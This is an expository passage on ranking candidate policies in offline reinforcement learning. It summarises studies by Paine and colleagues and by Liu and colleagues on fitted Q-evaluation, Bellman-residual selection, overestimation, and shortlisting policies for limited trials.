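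In *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Paine, Paduraru and colleagues trained 256 policies on each of ten simulated control tasks and ran every policy to measure its true value. For two training methods that keep a policy close to the logged actions, the ranking by fitted Q-evaluation correlated above 0.9 with the true ranking on most tasks. A third method, D4PG, has no such restriction, and its policies were hard to rank on the humanoid tasks. D4PG's value estimates from training sometimes ranked its policies highest when they were the worst. Fitted Q-evaluation reduced this overestimation but did not remove it.

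These results are consistent with the error bounds, in which a policy that stays close to the logged data has a density ratio with a small norm. But the results don't isolate the effect of staying close to the data, because the training methods also produced policies of different quality.

Liu and colleagues found much weaker rankings on two Atari games, Breakout and Seaquest. They sampled a million transitions, trained the candidate policies on half of them and used the other half for selection. Neither fitted Q-evaluation nor a method based on Bellman residuals consistently beat a random choice across five repetitions. Staying near the log can't fully explain success, since these candidates came from a method that also discourages unfamiliar actions. Liu and colleagues point to possible gaps in the log's coverage. They add that no early candidate had a nearly optimal value function, so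 the residual method tended to select functions whose residuals were small only because their values were small.

On smaller control tasks with good coverage, fitted Q-evaluation sometimes badly overestimated a single policy's value but usually ranked good policies near the top. Using it to choose ten candidates and then picking the one with the smallest estimated residual worked better than either method alone.

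An analyst who can run a limited trial can use the estimates to choose a shortlist rather than a single policy. Paine and colleagues measured how much value is lost by trying only the five highest-ranked policies and keeping the best. For policies trained to stay close to the logged behavior, the loss was often near zero. They worked only in simulation because measuring the true values of so many policies on physical robots is difficult. A high ranking doesn't show that a policy is safe to try. If every estimate is too high by the same amount, the ranking is still correct, but all five policies could be worse than the incumbent.
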